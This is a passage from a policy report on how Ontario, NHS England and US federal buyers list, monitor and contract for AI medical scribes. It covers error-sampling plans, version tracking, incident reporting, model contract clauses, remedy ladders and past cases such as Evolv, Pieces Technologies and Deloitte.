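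Gavin Tong of Accenture described another English scheme, the AI Airlock, at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting. Regulators and companies work out safety controls together, and qualifying devices go through provisional clinical use and real-world monitoring before they enter a national procurement framework. The scheme has concentrated on areas such as imaging and cardiac diagnosis, but a scribe list could also grant provisional places.

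### Performance indicators in UK contracts

Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, an authority must normally set and publish at least three key performance indicators before signing a contract worth more than £5 million including VAT. It must then assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the results. These duties cover large orders placed under frameworks, but not the frameworks themselves. They don't apply to NHS England's registry because it isn't a contract.

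Few scribe purchases would be large enough. At an assumed price of £50 per clinician per month, a four-year contract would have to cover about 2,100 clinicians to reach £5 million. A regional contract might cover that many, but a general practice's contract never would.

The authority also chooses the indicators, so it could publish results on uptime, helpdesk response times and user satisfaction without counting wrong drug names. A regional NHS buyer that wanted to use the Act well would make the rate of dangerous errors one of its three indicators.

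A separate duty applies to smaller contracts, from about £135,000 for central government and £208,000 for most other authorities. The authority must publish a notice within 30 days if a supplier's breach leads to termination, damages or a settlement, or if the supplier performs badly and fails to improve after a proper chance. Other authorities can treat that notice as a reason to exclude the supplier from their competitions. But these notices cover only failures that a buyer has detected, and a clinic that never samples its notes may not detect any.

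### What Infoway measured

In June, Canada Health Infoway (2026) published the largest study of listed scribes in everyday use. It reports six-month results from a programme that had enrolled 12,019 primary care clinicians. Researchers at Women's College Hospital in Toronto evaluated the programme.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Administrative burden | Nearly 70% of survey respondents reported a reduction |
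| Cognitive load | Almost 80% of respondents reported a reduction |
| Time saved | 1.11 hours a week during working hours and nearly an hour after hours, by clinicians' own estimates |
| Notes finished the same day | Up from 55.9% to nearly 75% |
| Value | More than 90% agreed that scribes added value to their practice |
| Completeness of notes | Up from 92.9% to 95.5% in some Ontario practices |

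These are good results for doctors, and some are based on more than opinion. But Infoway's announcement gives no rate of wrong drugs, invented findings or any other error. The nearest measure is completeness, which the researchers checked by reviewing patients' charts. A reviewer who has only the chart can see that a note records an examination but not whether it took place, so a scribe that invented findings could even score higher for completeness.

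The full evaluation may contain more. Empathia, one of the nine suppliers in the programme, reports in *Infoway's National AI Scribe Program Results Are In* that the researchers used usage data, three rounds of surveys, interviews and the chart review. They noted that clinicians still had to check and edit notes for accuracy. Empathia has a commercial interest in the results, and its summary doesn't mention an error rate either. It also says many suppliers expanded their products' functions during the programme, so many of the products in use at the end differed somewhat from those Infoway had screened.

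According to Canada Health Infoway's *Benefits Evaluation Reports*, the researchers were independent but followed a measurement framework that Infoway had set. Infoway tracked how many clinicians used their licences, and how often, each month across 11 jurisdictions. This is evidence that an agency can collect data from several competing suppliers. Infoway could have asked the suppliers for error reports through the same arrangements.

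### A reporting system for AI scribes

A list needs a way to detect when a product gets worse and a rule for what happens next. The system below assumes that an independent team tested each scribe before listing, as the last section proposed.

#### Recording the version

Every note should include the date and the product version, exact speech and language models, and template used to produce it. It should also include a fingerprint of the instructions, a short code calculated from their text. Changing a single word changes the code, so the agency could detect a supplier's edits without reading the instructions. This answers the objection that the instructions are a trade secret.

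If version 4.2 turned out to halve some doses, the record would also let the agency identify every clinic that had used it and every note to recheck. Ontario already requires suppliers to keep security logs for a long time, so keeping version records would add a modest burden.

Suppliers that rent a model should have to use a fixed, dated version wherever the developer offers one. Otherwise the developer could change the model without the supplier knowing.

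#### Defining a material change

A supplier should have to notify the agency, and pass a re-test, before it does any of the following:

- replaces or updates the speech model or the language model
- edits the instructions that control what goes into a note
- adds a function that writes to the patient's record or could influence treatment
- offers the product for a new language, specialty or type of visit

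Security patches and changes to the screen's appearance wouldn't require re-testing if they left the note-writing parts unchanged. Corrections to a clinician's own template wouldn't either, though the supplier should test the templates it provides.

The re-test could use fewer recordings than the original test, because the tester would run the same fresh recordings through both the old and new versions. Clinicians would then mark the notes from both. A new function would need its own test, since a tool that writes accurate notes may still give poor second opinions. NHS England already plans to add separate categories to its registry for new capabilities, and Ontario could likewise show doctors which functions its approval covers.

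Suppliers will object, with good reason, that re-testing delays improvements. A doctor who waits two months for an update may get worse notes than one who receives it immediately. An urgent safety fix should therefore go out at once and be tested afterwards. For planned upgrades, the supplier could release the new version to a small share of its clinics until testing finishes. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI medical devices agree a plan for certain future changes in advance, and a list's operator could do the same for routine model updates.

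#### Sampling live notes

Test recordings can't represent everything that happens in a clinic, so reviewers should also check a random sample of real notes. They would compare the scribe's draft with the recording, using the same error scale as the original test, to count the scribe's errors. They should also check the version the clinician signed to see how many of those errors the clinician left in.

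The agency, not the supplier, should pick the notes and limit how many come from one doctor. According to Empathia, about a third of clinicians in Infoway's programme accounted for 85 percent of the encounters, so a simple random sample would contain few notes from occasional users.

Ontario's privacy rules make it harder to check an AI scribe's notes after listing. Supply Ontario expects a scribe to destroy its notes and related personal information once the clinician has transferred the final note to the patient's record. One listed product, Aegira Scribe, works entirely on the clinic's own computer and by default keeps no recording after the session. These are good protections, but they leave a reviewer with nothing to check the note against. The province would need an exception for a small sample of visits, with the patient's consent, secure storage and deletion after review. The sample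 may still be unrepresentative, since patients discussing something sensitive, for example, may be more likely to refuse.

#### Reporting incidents

Random samples are poor at catching rare but serious errors. An AI scribe that confused two drugs once in 20,000 notes would almost never do so in a sample of 400. Clinicians should be able to report such errors from inside the product with one click, and the report should go to both the agency and the supplier.

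| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A fault that could affect many patients, such as doses changing in every note | The supplier warns all its clinics and the agency the same day |
| A note contributed to serious harm | The clinic or supplier tells the agency within two days |
| A dangerous error reached a signed note, without known harm | Five working days |
| The clinician caught the error before signing | The supplier includes it in a monthly total |

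Ontario's health ministry could say that it knew of no reports of patient harm, but without a system like this, a lack of reports is weak evidence that no patients were harmed.

#### Publishing the results

Every three months, the agency would publish each product's version history, its error rate in the sample and its reported incidents per 10,000 notes. It would have to show the sampled error rate most prominently, because incident counts depend on how willing clinics are to report. The supplier that makes reporting easiest could look like the most dangerous one on the list.

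### How many notes to check

Suppose a scribe made serious errors in 2 percent of its notes when the agency listed it, and an update has doubled that to 4 percent. The agency wants at least an 80 percent chance of noticing within a month, and is willing to accept a false alarm in about 5 percent of the months in which nothing has changed. The standard formula gives the number of notes:

n = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 391

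The figure 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 80 percent chance of detection. The formula is an approximation, so the table below uses exact probabilities for round numbers of notes.

| Notes checked in the month | Serious errors that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of an alarm at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 or more | 5% | 37% |
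| 200 | 8 or more | 5% | 55% |
| 400 | 13 or more | 6% | 81% |
| 600 | 18 or more | 6% | 92% |

Detecting the doubling therefore requires a sample of about 400 notes a month for each product. A sample of 100 would miss it more than half the time.

The stakes justify a fairly large sample. In February 2026, clinicians in Infoway's programme recorded about 1.22 million encounters, or roughly 165 for each of its 7,400 active users. At that rate, a scribe with 500 users would produce 82,500 notes a month, and the rise from 2 to 4 percent would add about 1,650 notes with serious errors, though clinicians would catch some of them.

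An alarm shouldn't lead straight to suspension, because with 29 products checked every month, the agency would get more than 20 false alarms a year even if no scribe had changed. It could check another 400 notes after each alarm and act only if both samples reached the limit, which would cut false alarms to about one a year. This rule would confirm a real doubling in any given month only 66 percent of the time, but a lasting one would be very unlikely to go undetected for long, since the chance that the first sample stayed below the limit three months in a row is less than 1 percent.

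The main difficulty is cost. If a clinician needs ten minutes per note, as in the earlier estimates, checking 400 notes takes 67 hours. Doing this monthly for each of 29 products at C$200 an hour would cost about C$4.6 million a year, more than three times the estimated cost of the yearly test. Checking 400 notes per product each quarter would cut this to about C$1.5 million, but the agency might take months longer to notice a problem.

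A better compromise would be to check every product quarterly, and to check 400 notes from any product in the month after a material change, when its error rate is most likely to shift. Software could also track all notes with little extra work, for instance by counting how often clinicians correct a drug name. A sudden rise in corrections would be a reason to check more notes. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the scribe might have improved or its users might have stopped checking for errors.

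The agency should also check the reviewers by mixing some previously marked notes into each batch, because Fox and colleagues showed how much error counts vary when reviewers apply different standards. If reviewers find twice as many errors in the old notes as before, a similar rise in the new notes may come from stricter reviewing rather than a change in the scribe.

### Suspension and removal

Neither Supply Ontario nor NHS England appears to have announced suspending or removing any scribe supplier for poor performance. But two suppliers, SpeechMD and Scrubs Co-Pilot, have disappeared from Ontario's list. Canadian Healthcare Technology named both among the original 20 in June 2025. The list had shrunk to 18 suppliers by January 2026, and in July it had 29 but included neither of them.

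The two suppliers no longer on Supply Ontario's page may have withdrawn, gone out of business or changed their names. The page gives no reason, so a doctor who bought either product in 2025 can't tell from it whether to worry. When WHO removed Meril's diagnostic tests, buyers learned which products were removed and why. Ontario could keep former suppliers on its page with the date and reason they left.

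Removing a bad product can also be legally difficult. Under the Procurement Act, an authority may remove a supplier that no longer meets a dynamic market's membership conditions, after giving it reasons. But if those conditions concern only the company, a decline in the quality of its AI scribe's notes doesn't breach them. The NHS registry notice explains how suppliers join but sets out no procedure for removing one. An agency should therefore write into the terms, before suppliers sign, that continued listing depends on the product's results and on honest reporting.

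The agency's response should match the severity of the problem. If two samples reached the limit, the agency could mark the product "under review" and stop new clinics from signing up. If it confirmed a dangerous fault, it would suspend the product and order the supplier to go back to the last version that passed. A software supplier can often restore an old version within hours, whereas a manufacturer has to recall faulty vests one by one. Going back works only if the supplier still has access to the old model, which is another reason to require fixed versions.

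Removal would follow if the supplier failed a second re-test, hid a material change or repeatedly missed reporting deadlines. Clinics' contracts would determine what they could then claim from the supplier.

An agency may be reluctant to remove a product because doing so draws attention to its decision to approve it. Suspension would also disrupt clinics, and some doctors might switch to an unlisted AI scribe that nobody has checked. Automatic triggers, announced in advance, would leave less room for delay. Supply Ontario already requires suppliers to let clinicians retrieve their data and move smoothly to another product when a service ends. A suspension notice should go directly to every clinic using the product, name the affected versions and dates, and explain which notes to recheck, because the errors stay in patients' records after clinics stop using the scribe.

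## Contract terms and remedies when a product fails

Suspending a faulty AI scribe prevents more bad notes, but it doesn't compensate a clinic for the hours its doctors spend rechecking the old ones. For that, the clinic needs a promise it can enforce against the supplier. Under the rule of privity, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the clinic's rights depend on who signed the contract with the supplier.

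### Who can claim

In Ontario, the supplier signs a master agreement with the government and a separate agreement with each clinic. Suppose a supplier promised Supply Ontario a yearly security report, but its agreement with the clinic doesn't mention one. If the report never arrives and hackers steal the clinic's recordings, the clinic suffers the loss but has no promise of a report to enforce. Supply Ontario could sue over the missing report, but courts usually compensate a party only for its own losses, and Supply Ontario has lost little.

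A drafter can close this gap by repeating each promise in the clinic's agreement, or by stating in the master agreement that clinics may enforce it. English law has allowed the second method since the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, but public contracts often exclude it.

Buyers who rely on a central contract they didn't sign can be left without a remedy. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), public hospitals and clinics in California accused drug companies of overcharging them under pricing agreements between the companies and the federal government. The agreements were meant to get such clinics a discount, but the US Supreme Court held that the clinics couldn't sue under them. The court relied partly on the wording of the drug-pricing law, so the case doesn't settle the question for every central contract, but a clinic would be unwise to assume it could sue under a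 different one.

NHS England's registry avoids the problem because each NHS organisation holds its own contract and can enforce all of it. But each organisation must also negotiate its own contract, and a single general practice has little bargaining power.

In the United States, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of a new federal AI clause, defined the contractor as the company with the direct contract. For many software purchases that company is a reseller, which may not be able to pay a large claim. A similar problem arises when an AI scribe company rents its language model from another developer. The clinic can claim from the scribe company, which must then try to recover the money under the developer's terms.

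Patients have no contract with the supplier, so they cannot bring a contract claim against it. A patient harmed by a wrong dose can sue the clinician for negligence. The patient could also try to sue the supplier, but would have to show that the supplier was careless and that this caused the harm. In its defence, the supplier would point out that a clinician had signed the note.

A new EU directive on product liability will better protect patients. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can't use a contract to escape this liability.

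### What the model clauses require

Several public bodies have written contract terms for AI, but few of the terms are compulsory. The compulsory ones mostly concern access and information. They let a buyer find out that a product is failing but do not specify what the supplier owes if it does.

#### The White House memorandum

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also known as M-25-22, sets out the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) rules for how US federal agencies buy AI. It has applied since 30 September 2025 to contracts from new solicitations and to extensions of old ones. It exempts national security systems and common software that has some AI in it, such as a word processor, but would cover a product whose main function is AI, such as an AI scribe.

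Under OMB's instructions, agencies "must include" contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. Independent evaluations must use the agency's own data, which suppliers shouldn't see, and suppliers must give the agency the access and time it needs. An agency may let the supplier run the tests, but it must then watch closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to check.

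OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one falls short. It asks them to "consider" requiring notice of new features. Its list of contract terms does not include indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses) or any other compensation. An agency could therefore follow every compulsory instruction and still have no agreed remedy if it proved that its AI scribe invents symptoms.

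OMB also bars contract terms that stop an agency from sharing test results internally. The rule doesn't cover publication, so a supplier could agree to tests and still try to keep the results from buyers outside the agency.

#### GSA's AI clause

GSA's clause is newer and more specific. The agency proposed it on 6 March 2026 through the comment process for its schedule contracts instead of ordinary rulemaking. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called that choice surprising. After industry objected, GSA published a revised draft in June and the final wording at the end of September.

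The clause took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that the agency can use before formal rulemaking, which is still to come. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts in an update on 6 November. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, assistants, agents and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides conflicting terms of service, including those users accept with a click.

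Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes its main terms:

- The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.
- The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety.
- The contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change that makes the product materially more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its job.
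- The government may suspend use "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with performance issues.
- If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25 percent of the order's value.

The right to suspend is the most useful of these, because the buyer can stop first and argue about fault later. The duty on accuracy is much weaker, because a contractor that made reasonable efforts has met it even if its product names the wrong drug. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the same phrase broadly. A numerical limit on errors would be harder to misuse, and the supplier would know what it had agreed to.

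The rule on changes has two weaknesses. The supplier gives notice after the change, and at the rate of use in Infoway's programme, a scribe with 500 users would write about 19,000 notes in those seven days. The supplier also decides whether the product got worse, so one that didn't test its update might sincerely believe it had nothing to report.

The cap on decommissioning costs is 25 percent of the price, so an artificially low price makes the cap too low. In October, MeriTalk (2026) reported a GSA deal with a small company that offers agencies pilot projects for $1. If such an order carried the clause, the cap would be 25 cents.

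#### The voluntary models

A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, last updated in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary and aren't official EU law. They have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Both follow the structure of the EU's AI Act, with duties on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The buyer and supplier set out the required accuracy levels, and how to measure them, in an annex. This is better than requiring "reasonable efforts", but it helps little if the annex is vague.

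The EU clauses leave liability, payment and acceptance to the main contract. That is reasonable because they must fit 27 legal systems, but it means a hospital could attach them to a contract that limits the supplier's liability to almost nothing.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes AI clauses for government buyers to copy and adapt. Some of them let the buyer require suppliers to disclose and get approval for using AI before they use it in the work they were hired to do. GSA's clause doesn't apply to AI that contractors use only internally.

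The GovAI Coalition, which publishes the AI FactSheet, also offers a template agreement for AI suppliers. Members may edit or ignore the template. Such an agreement could make the FactSheet much more valuable. A supplier risks little by writing "90% response accuracy" on a form, but it must be able to prove the figure if its contract repeats it as a promise.

| Subject | OMB memorandum | GSA clause | EU model clauses |
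|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding on agencies, though some parts only encourage | Mandatory in covered contracts since 19 October 2026 | Voluntary |
| Performance | Encourages standards | Reasonable efforts | Levels set in an annex |
| Testing and audit | Contract must allow regular evaluation | Government may assess the model | Buyer may audit |
| Changes | Agencies should consider requiring notice | Notice within seven days if the product gets materially worse | Supplier updates its documents after a substantial change |
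| Failures | Encourages a duty to fix them | Notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause | Supplier must correct a system that breaches the clauses |
| Compensation | No term | Decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the order | Left to the main contract |

A clause also needs a test that both sides can apply. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a buyer can turn a principle into a contract term. For example, the buyer restates "human oversight" as a requirement that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Users then test these functions in realistic scenarios before the buyer accepts the product. The paper is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that contracts written this way lead to fewer failures, but the method would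 at least expose promises that nobody knows how to check.

### How a performance figure can mislead

A contract can set a numerical performance target and still protect the buyer poorly. New York City's police use ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that sends officers to suspected gunfire, under a contract with a 90 percent accuracy target. In a June 2024 audit, the city's comptroller, Brad Lander, reported that the company had met the target in almost every borough, but that officers had confirmed a shooting after only 8 to 20 percent of alerts in the months sampled from 2022 and 2023.

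Both findings were correct, because the contract's figure counted shootings the system missed but not false alarms. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 shootings, judged 47 alerts unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. The auditors calculated that officers spent 427 hours that month on those 771 alerts.

In simplified form, the contract's figure was:

score = shootings detected ÷ (shootings detected + shootings missed)

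If the system had missed eight shootings that month, its score would have been 122 ÷ 130, or 94 percent. If it had also sent officers to 5,000 more car backfires and fireworks, the score would still have been 94 percent, because false alarms don't appear in the formula. The share of alerts that led to a confirmed shooting would have fallen from 13 percent to 2 percent. The supplier could therefore improve its score by making the system more sensitive, while police answered more false alarms and more residents found officers at their door looking for a gunman.

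The contract measured recall, the share of shootings the system detects. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns that non-experts sometimes confuse precision with accuracy, and that improving recall may worsen precision. It advises buyers to ask technical experts what each measure means for false positives and false negatives. If New York had set a limit on both kinds of error, it would at least have had to decide how many wasted trips to accept for each shooting detected.

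The police and the company objected that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily a false one. They were right, since a gunman may take the shell casings and leave before officers arrive, so confirmed shootings are a poor basis for a contractual limit on false alarms. But the same uncertainty affects the measure the city did use, because a missed shooting could count against the company only if the police learned about it some other way. A better contract would have included controlled tests, with blank shots and fireworks at known times and places, because the right answers would be known in advance.

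Lander advised the police to evaluate the system properly before renewing. In December 2024 the city renewed the contract for three years at about $22 million.

A scribe contract that promised to "capture 98 percent of clinically relevant information" would have the same weakness, and would also leave the supplier to decide what is relevant. A stronger version might read:

> In each sample of 400 notes, no more than 12 may contain a serious error. A serious error may be something missing, wrong or invented. Two clinicians chosen by the agency compare each note with its recording, using the agency's published examples.

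This wording specifies what counts as an error, who judges it and how many errors are too many. The limit of 12 errors is just below the alarm level in the monthly sampling plan.

### What buyers obtained after three failures

Buyers of failed or overstated AI have sometimes obtained something, but rarely through a performance clause in their own contract.

#### Evolv

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to check people for weapons as they walk through, and more than 800 schools used them. On 26 November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of exaggerating what the scanners could do, including by claiming that they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. According to the complaint, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student in October 2022. School officials then raised the sensitivity,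 and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The order bans unsupported claims about detection and false alarms. It also required the company to let schools cancel contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. Evolv's contracts generally committed customers for several years, so these schools needed a federal regulator to let them cancel early. Schools that signed later got no right to cancel from the order, even if they had relied on the same claims.

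These schools could have asked, at no expense, for a clause letting them end the contract if the scanners missed an agreed target. Some suppliers would have refused, which would have been useful to know before signing.

#### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital doctors. Of the three cases, this product is the closest to an AI scribe. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. On 18 September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were likely inaccurate.

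A rate that low is hard to prove. A tester would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. At ten minutes per note, that is 50,000 hours of clinicians' time. A hospital could have asked whether anyone had checked that many notes, even without knowing how Pieces had reached its figure.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, the company must either explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The hospitals received better information but no money. The settlement binds only Pieces, so other companies that sell to hospitals can still publish accuracy figures without an explanation until someone investigates them.

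#### Deloitte

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that penalises people on welfare benefits. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that it cited academic works that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version published in October added a disclosure that Deloitte had used a generative AI model for part of the work.

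Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of more than A$97,000, about 22 percent of the price. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Whether a partial refund was enough depends on how far one trusts that assurance, since readers used the citations to judge the rest of the report.

This was the only one of the three cases in which the buyer got money back, and the instalment gave both sides an obvious sum to settle on. A clinic can keep similar leverage by paying its supplier monthly instead of a year in advance. But the department didn't find the errors itself and was lucky that a specialist read the report closely. A clinic can't count on the same luck, because nobody outside it will read its patients' notes.

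### A remedy ladder for a scribe contract

A remedy ladder sets out in advance what the supplier must do as a failure gets worse. The ladder below would appear in both the master agreement and each clinic's contract, so that either the agency or the clinic could enforce it. It uses the agency's monthly or quarterly samples. The agency's result would bind both sides unless the supplier obtained a different result from two new reviewers within ten days, so a clinic would not have to prove that its own notes contained errors.

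| Step | What triggers it | What the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correction | A clinician reports a serious error, or one sample has 13 or more in 400 notes | An explanation within five working days, and a fix |
| 2. Half fees | A second sample also has 13 or more | Half the monthly fee back to every clinic, from the month of the first sample until a sample is within the limit |
| 3. Rollback and recheck | The agency confirms a dangerous fault and suspends the version | The last version that passed, within 48 hours, and payment for clinicians' time rechecking the affected notes |
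| 4. Compensation | The product contributes to a patient's injury or a privacy breach | The clinic's losses and legal costs, in proportion to the supplier's share of the blame, up to C$2 million per incident |
| 5. Free exit | The fault lasts more than 60 days, or the supplier hid a material change | Release from the contract, a refund of prepaid fees, and the clinic's data in a usable form |
| 6. Removal | The supplier fails a second re-test, hides a material change or keeps missing reporting deadlines | No new customers through the list, and continued duties under steps 3 to 5 |

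Steps 1 to 3 apply even if a clinician signed the faulty notes. Otherwise the supplier could answer every claim by pointing to the signature, and the clinics that reviewed notes least carefully would lose their refund as well as their patients' trust. Step 4 divides the blame, because a doctor who signed a prescription without reading it contributed to the harm.

#### A worked example

Suppose a supplier charges C$100 per clinician per month and has 500 users, which brings in C$600,000 a year. On 1 March it moves to a new language model. The agency samples 400 notes from March and finds 15 serious errors. It finds 14 in a second sample, so it marks the product "under review". In late April, reviewers discover that the new model sometimes halves the doses of certain drugs. The agency suspends the version, and the supplier restores the old one.

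By then, a three-doctor clinic has produced about 990 notes with the faulty version, if each doctor writes the 165 notes a month that Infoway's users averaged. The clinic can find these notes by the version recorded on each one, then search them for the affected drugs, which one-fifth of them mention. Checking those 198 notes against prescriptions takes 6.6 hours at two minutes each.

| | Three-doctor clinic | All 500 users |
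|---|---|---|
| Half fees for March and April | C$300 | C$50,000 |
| Rechecking affected notes, at C$200 an hour | C$1,320 | C$220,000 |
| Total | C$1,620 | C$270,000 |
| Total as a share of yearly fees | 45% | 45% |

Version records protect the supplier as well as its customers, because without them the clinics would have to recheck every note from those two months. That would cost C$1.1 million across all users, nearly two years of the supplier's revenue, and a small company would probably go bankrupt before paying it.

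The clinic's refund is small compared with the cost of rechecking. Many software contracts offer only a reduced fee when a service goes down, and a contract like that would leave this clinic to cover more than 80 percent of its costs.

A clinic is also unlikely to go to court over C$1,620. The supplier should therefore deduct the money automatically from its next invoices once the agency publishes its findings. If the supplier doesn't, the agency could claim for all the clinics together, provided the contracts give it that power.

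Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that punishes the supplier instead of reflecting a genuine interest of the buyer. They would probably enforce a term that halves the fees, because the clinic received a worse product than it paid for, but they might reject a fixed fine of C$50,000 per wrong drug name.

### Why suppliers resist liability

Suppliers often offer contracts that cap their liability at the fees for the previous 12 months. For the three-doctor clinic, that is C$3,600, which would cover the costs in the example but almost none of an injured patient's claim. Some suppliers also ask the customer to indemnify them. US law largely protects federal agencies from open-ended promises of this kind, because officials may not commit money that Congress hasn't approved. A private clinic has no such protection unless the master agreement excludes such promises.

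Some of the resistance is reasonable. A company that charges C$100 a month can't insure every decision a doctor makes. It doesn't see what happens after the note leaves its system, it relies on a model developer that accepts little liability, and one bad update can affect all its customers at once.

Suppliers' lobbying has also influenced public contracts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA's revisions between March and June included a cap on decommissioning costs, and written notice with a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. PSC (2026), a trade body for federal contractors, welcomed several changes but still asked for lighter compliance burdens and a phased start. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised other objections, including to the treatment of open-source models, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI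 clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

A central agency has much more bargaining power than a clinic. Ontario used that power to reward bidders for accepting its standard contract unchanged, and other agencies could use theirs to obtain escalating remedies for product failure.

Fee refunds start only after a second bad sample, which a scribe with a steady 2 percent error rate would have by chance about once in 20 years. This answers another complaint suppliers might make, that random variation would trigger the ladder unfairly.

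#### Insurance and price

Today a patient injured because of a bad note in Canada would probably be compensated through the doctor. Most Canadian doctors belong to the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends members and compensates patients when members are found negligent. Ontario reimburses much of its doctors' membership fees. So unless the association recovers a share of the compensation from the supplier, the public pays for part of the supplier's mistakes, and the supplier has less reason to prevent them.

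The supplier could buy its own insurance. Ordinary business policies may not be enough, because several large American insurers asked regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered specialist policies that pay out when an AI system performs worse than its developer promised. An insurer needs to know how the system normally performs before selling such a policy, and most scribe companies have no independent figure to offer.

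The price of insurance would depend on how often serious faults occur. If the fault in the worked example happened once every five years, it would cost an average of C$54,000 a year, or C$9 per user per month. Doubling that to cover the insurer's expenses and profit gives C$18, on top of a C$100 subscription. If the fault happened every year, the same calculation would give C$90, which few clinics would pay. These sums leave out injuries to patients, which are rarer but could cost far more.

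Nobody yet knows which figure is more accurate, so insurers have to guess, and cautious guesses lead to higher premiums. An agency that tested every product, sampled live notes and published the results would give insurers the data to set a price. A supplier with few errors could then pay a lower premium and charge doctors less than a careless competitor, which would give doctors a reason to care about error rates even if they never read the agency's reports.

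## Whether a purchasing list can stand in for regulation

A list with independent tests, checks on live notes and automatic refunds would do much of a safety regulator's work. Ontario could set one up without waiting for Health Canada to decide that AI scribes are its responsibility. Legal scholars were debating whether governments should use purchasing this way well before the first scribe list opened.

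### The case for regulating through purchasing

A public body that buys software often adopts policy decisions built into it, as Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). For example, when a court buys a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend, in practice the developer usually decides how many harmless people the tool may label dangerous in order to catch one more dangerous person. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking, which in American law means using expert advice, hearing from the public and giving reasons.

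Their argument supports purchasing as a safety tool only on conditions that Ontario's list didn't meet. Supply Ontario consulted health agencies and doctors' organisations, but there is no sign that anyone asked patients whether a bidder's head office being in the province should count for more than the accuracy of its notes. David Rubenstein, an American law professor, is more enthusiastic about purchasing as a safety tool. In *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021), he argues that the US government should weigh safeguards such as transparency and fairness before it awards a contract, so that companies compete on them as well as on price.

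One practical advantage is that an agency can put a requirement in a tender without a new statute. Ontario does have an AI statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, it has let the province regulate how public bodies use AI, and even prohibit some uses, since January 2025, but the responsible ministry had not identified any uses to prohibit by the end of her audit. The Act governs public bodies, and most family doctors run private practices, so it probably wouldn't cover them, but a contract with the supplier can still protect their patients.

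The state also has buying power. In the mid-1980s GSA ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags, at a time when few new cars had them. Congress later required airbags in all new passenger cars from the 1998 model year. It is unclear how much the order hastened the law, but it gave Ford a reason to build the cars. Ontario had similar leverage over scribe suppliers, who dropped most of their objections to its standard contract in return for points.

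That leverage is weaker higher up the supply chain. A scribe company with 500 users in Ontario will go to some trouble to stay on the list. The developer that supplies its language model has customers all over the world, so a complaint from the province would have little effect on it.

For AI, the main advantage of a purchasing list over regulation is speed. Ontario had a list of AI scribes in April 2025, five months before the UK launched a commission to consider how to regulate AI in healthcare. However, an early check is useful only if it would catch a bad product, and Ontario's mostly would not have, because its evaluators tested each scribe on only two recordings.

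### Whether a buyer can do a regulator's job

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, has made the fullest case against relying on public buyers to regulate AI. He calls the idea a "regulatory hallucination" in the subtitle of his article *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues there, and in his book *Digital Technologies and Public Procurement* (2024), that buyers lack a regulator's skills, independence and incentives.

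Sanchez-Graells worries that buyers who lack the skills to judge a technical claim will rely on the supplier's account, or on standards that the industry helped to write. Companies would then set the rules, though the government would appear to. Ontario's evaluators relied on suppliers in this way when they accepted the companies' word on where they stored patients' data.

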